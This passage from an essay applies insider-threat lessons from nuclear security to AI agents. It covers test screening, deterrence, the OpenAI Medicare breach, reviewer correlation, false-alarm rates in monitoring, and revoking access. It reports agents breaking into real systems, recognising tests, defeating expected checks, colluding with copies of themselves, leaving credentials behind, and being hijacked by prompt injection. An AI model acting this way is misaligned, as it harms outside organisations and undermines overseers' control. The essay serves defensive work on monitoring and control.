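Even so, a large number of tests can miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in 1 test out of 1,000, there is about a 5% chance that 3,000 independent tests will all be clean. An operator who has run 3,000 clean tests can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is much lower. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, the operator would need about 300,000 clean tests.

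The tests also have to measure what the agent would do in real use. Bunn and Sagan describe a company guarding a US nuclear weapons plant that was rated "outstanding" in mock attacks and received $2.2 million in bonuses. Its managers had been telling the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. An agent that recognises a test has a similar advantage, even if nobody warns it.

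Screening results also go out of date whenever the model changes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of its models that broke into real companies' systems during exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, but an operator who had tested only one of these models could easily have been wrong about the other.

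Prompt injection resembles coercion because it can turn a well-behaved agent against its user in the middle of a task. Agents ignore most injected instructions, so Pillar Security exaggerates when it calls a hijacked agent "perfectly obedient, to whoever spoke last", but no test before deployment can rule out a hijacking. Screening is useful for choosing between models, but it is a poor reason to give the chosen model more access than it needs.

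### Deterrence

Employees tempted to steal have to consider whether they will be caught and what they would lose. Pillar Security points out that an operator can't fire an agent, scare it or send it to training. An operator can end an agent's session, but the session was going to end anyway. Some of OpenAI's agents took extra risks for other agents just before their own budgets ran out.

Agents do respond to the prospect of detection, but OpenAI's agents responded by trying to defeat the check they expected rather than by behaving more honestly.

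Even warning agents about an attack can backfire. After a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into running a harmful prompt, staff shared the prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack and might follow the instructions. Staff added distinctive text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

If punishment can't deter an agent, any penalty has to fall on a person or a company. The 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows how hard it can be to impose one, even when nobody disputes which company was involved.

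### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament:

- **19 June.** An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data.
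- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon.
- **15 September.** The agency's security team confirmed that the portal had a flaw.
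- **19 September.** The news reached the Prime Minister's office, three months after the breach.

OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of the server's internal files and settings and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

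In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

Criminal punishment seems unlikely. In September, Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties. When a journalist asked Albanese whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. Hacking laws are generally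 written for people who intend to break in, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended to do so.

The government has accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company whose model engages in harmful conduct if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then focus on what the company did beforehand, without having to establish the agent's intent. The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines will be enough, because AI companies are so wealthy, and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable.

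### Who answers for an agent

The Medicare case was relatively simple because OpenAI both developed and ran the agent. More often, several parties are involved. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agents' security among developers, the companies that deploy agents, toolmakers, the outside services that agents use, and users. For the agent that cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class, the responsible parties could be Anthropic, OpenClaw's programmers, the booking software's provider, and Andrew, the customer.

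Dividing the work this way makes sense because each party controls something the others don't. But it is a weak deterrent if each can blame the others. After the Hugging Face attack, an expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) warned that institutions must not use "The AI went rogue" to avoid responsibility. Contracts and laws can prevent this by specifying in advance who pays for each kind of harm.

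Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. The Australian review addresses this in two ways. Bot Mutiny lists recommendations to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, and to explore legal protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. A "failure to prevent" law could also help if courts decide that reasonable steps include checking what a company's agents have done.

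Managers have to decide whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user. Anthropic's engineers are still working this out and think the answer may be a mixture. If an agent uses an employee's account, investigators may be unable to tell which of them deleted a file. A separate identity solves that problem, but managers still need to name a person responsible for the agent so that there is someone to deter.

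### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means nobody can complete a dangerous act alone. CoSAI applies this to software by saying an agent that can write code should not be able to deploy it. The agent proposes a change, a person reviews it, and a separate system deploys it.

People get tired of approving things, so operators may want a second agent to do some of the reviewing. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same faults. If each misses a given fault with probability p, the chance that both miss it is:

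p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. With p at 5%, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both miss a fault | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 0.8 | about 4% | 19% |
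| 1 | 5% | none |

The correlation of 0.8 is illustrative rather than measured, but two copies of one model might well come close to it because they had the same training. The second copy would then add little, even though it catches 95% of faults alone.

An operator can measure the correlation between two reviewers' misses by planting 1,000 faults. If each reviewer misses 50 and their misses are independent, only two or three faults should get past both. If 40 get past both, the correlation is about 0.8. Replacing one reviewer with a person, a different developer's model or an ordinary testing program should lower it. Models from different developers may still miss some of the same faults, since much of their training text overlaps. Giving the second reviewer the code without the author's explanation can also help, because the explanation might mislead both reviewers in the same way.

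The formula describes honest mistakes, but insiders also conspire. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of insider crimes were conspiracies. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none rated a group of insiders that way.

Two agents may be easier to subvert at once than two people. The thieves in Northern Ireland had to kidnap two families, but one hidden instruction could hijack both the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it, if both read the file containing it. Copies of a model may also cooperate without an attacker, as OpenAI's agents did. An operator can reduce these risks by blocking other contact between the two agents and requiring a person to approve the most dangerous changes.

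### Monitoring and the base-rate problem

Employers monitor staff for signs of trouble, and there are often many. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of sabotage by computer staff in which 97% of the culprits had already worried a colleague or supervisor, and the organisation had ignored the signs. An agent doesn't show human warning signs such as complaining about a boss or arriving late, but it leaves a detailed record of its actions, so an operator can monitor it much more closely than an employer can monitor a person.

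The difficulty is that harmful actions are rare. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson explained in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) why this makes most alerts false, even when the detector is accurate. Take a million actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector that flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
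|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.9 | about 10,000 |

Only about one alert in a thousand is real. At five minutes per alert, investigating them all would take more than 800 hours. A detector that caught every harmful action would add only 0.1 real alerts on average. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.001% would leave about 10 false alarms, so half of all alerts would be real. Axelsson therefore identified the false alarm rate as the main limit on how useful a detector can be.

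Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions. At those rates, the same million actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms and 8 true alarms. But this reviewer blocks commands itself, so a false alarm usually makes the agent try again instead of taking up an analyst's time.

Too many false alarms lead people to ignore the real ones. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a US site that stores weapons-grade uranium. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been setting off ten times as many false alarms as the old one. The guards did not check the alarms, or the sound of the protesters hammering on the building. People may also fail to act on an alert they recognise as real, as OpenAI's staff did when they let their evaluation continue after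 the June alert.

A second detector can reduce how many alerts people have to check. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms remain, along with almost all the real ones, so about one alert in 11 is real. As with reviewers, the benefit shrinks if the two detectors make the same mistakes.

Operators can also look for events that rarely occur in normal work, such as an attempt to change the sandbox's own settings. CoSAI wants containment that "fails loudly", meaning that a boundary raises an alert when it blocks something suspicious. CoSAI also wants operators to compare these alerts across sessions, which could reveal many agents testing the same limit.

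Detectors built for employees often work poorly on agents. Opening 1,000 files at three in the morning is unusual for an employee but may be normal for an agent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that monitoring designed around human actions may not be enough for long tasks with several agents.

The monitoring system needs protection from the people and agents it monitors. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. An agent should likewise be unable to read investigators' notes or change its own logs. CoSAI recommends logs in which each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so that anyone checking them can detect a change. An agent that monitors other agents is also an insider. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at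 guarded non-nuclear sites.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Incidents can go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its own tests. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all such evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. In the most serious, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

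By the time Anthropic published its findings, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had not known the test machines were online. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If the detector in the earlier example had examined each run once, it would have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs along with the six real ones. A company that knows what to look for can manage that number, and Anthropic knew from OpenAI's disclosure. Bunn and Sagan recommended the same kind of sharing for nuclear security in 2014. Nuclear plant operators already routinely exchanged reports on safety accidents, but had nothing similar for security.

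The review still missed an incident because Anthropic's search of the transcripts, which used an agent, left out a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found those runs, which included a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents took place in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards, much as insider programmes have long covered contractors.

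Isolation can make monitoring harder. The virtual machine around Anthropic's Cowork, for example, shut out customers' endpoint detection software, which looks for suspicious activity on each computer. Companies that are legally or contractually required to monitor every computer may not accept this. An operator who wants both strong isolation and live monitoring has to build the monitoring into the sandbox from the start.

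### Removing access

Employers are supposed to cancel a person's accounts as soon as the person leaves. The timing matters because resentment is a common motive for sabotage. In the sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of cases followed a dismissal, dispute, demotion or similar event.

An operator can revoke an agent's access much more often than a human insider's, because doing so doesn't interrupt a career. CoSAI recommends revoking an agent's credentials automatically at the end of each task. Each Cowork session gets its own limited token, and cancelling that token doesn't affect the user's own access. Revoking access this often is less convenient for recurring jobs, such as the Frontier Model Forum's example of an agent that updates a calendar from an inbox every day.

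CoSAI also recommends "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent as soon as its use of credentials looks abnormal. These can stop an attack faster than any person could, but the base-rate problem applies to them too. A breaker that wrongly reacted to 1% of a million harmless actions would interrupt legitimate work about 10,000 times. Circuit breakers are therefore better suited to rare, dangerous actions, such as requesting administrator access.

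Cancelling a credential doesn't remove what an agent has left behind. OpenAI's agents created an administrator account, and later agents regained control of a service using keys that earlier agents had stored there. The operator also has to look for saved notes, scheduled jobs and changed settings.

Ending a session also doesn't change how the model behaves. An employer who dismisses a dishonest accountant can hire a different person, but the agent's next session uses the same model and may do the same thing again. Withdrawing the model from every task at once would solve this, but would also stop all the work that depends on it. An operator needs another model or trained staff ready to take over, and should practise the switch before an emergency.

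Organisations often avoid such drills because holding them suggests that their precautions might fail. Bunn and Sagan describe a Japanese prefecture that planned a drill in 2010 for a combined earthquake and nuclear accident. The nuclear safety agency advised that this would cause needless anxiety, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. The following year, an earthquake and tsunami led to the Fukushima nuclear accident.

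### Replay, copying, inspection and retraining

Operators can replay an incident involving an agent with one detail changed, as Anthropic's researchers did when they added reminders to the Mythos 5 run. An employer can ask an employee why something happened but can't rerun the event. Replays depend on good records, including the files and replies the agent received at the time.

Copying an agent lets an operator test a change on a duplicate before using the changed agent for real work. The operator can also give several copies the same task and compare the results. If one copy out of five tries to contact an unfamiliar address, that is worth investigating, but the comparison can miss a fault that all five share.

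An operator can read everything an agent wrote and every tool call it made, while monitoring an employee this closely would be intolerable and often illegal. These records may contain private information about users or customers, so the operator has to limit who can read them. Many models also write out their reasoning before acting, but recent evidence suggests that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they will do. Research on AI control therefore develops safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to undermine the people overseeing it.

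Retraining can correct a fault in every copy of a model at once, whereas a company has to train its employees one by one, and they may forget. Anthropic plans more training to address how far Mythos 5 went to publish a malicious software package. But the correction may be incomplete or cause a new problem elsewhere, so the operator has to repeat the screening tests afterwards.

Most operators rent their models. They can keep records, replay incidents and run extra copies, but only the developer can examine the model's internal workings or retrain it. An operator whose agent misbehaves may have to wait for the developer to decide whether the fault is worth fixing. A contract can specify how quickly the developer must respond to a report and whether the operator may keep using the previous version in the meantime.
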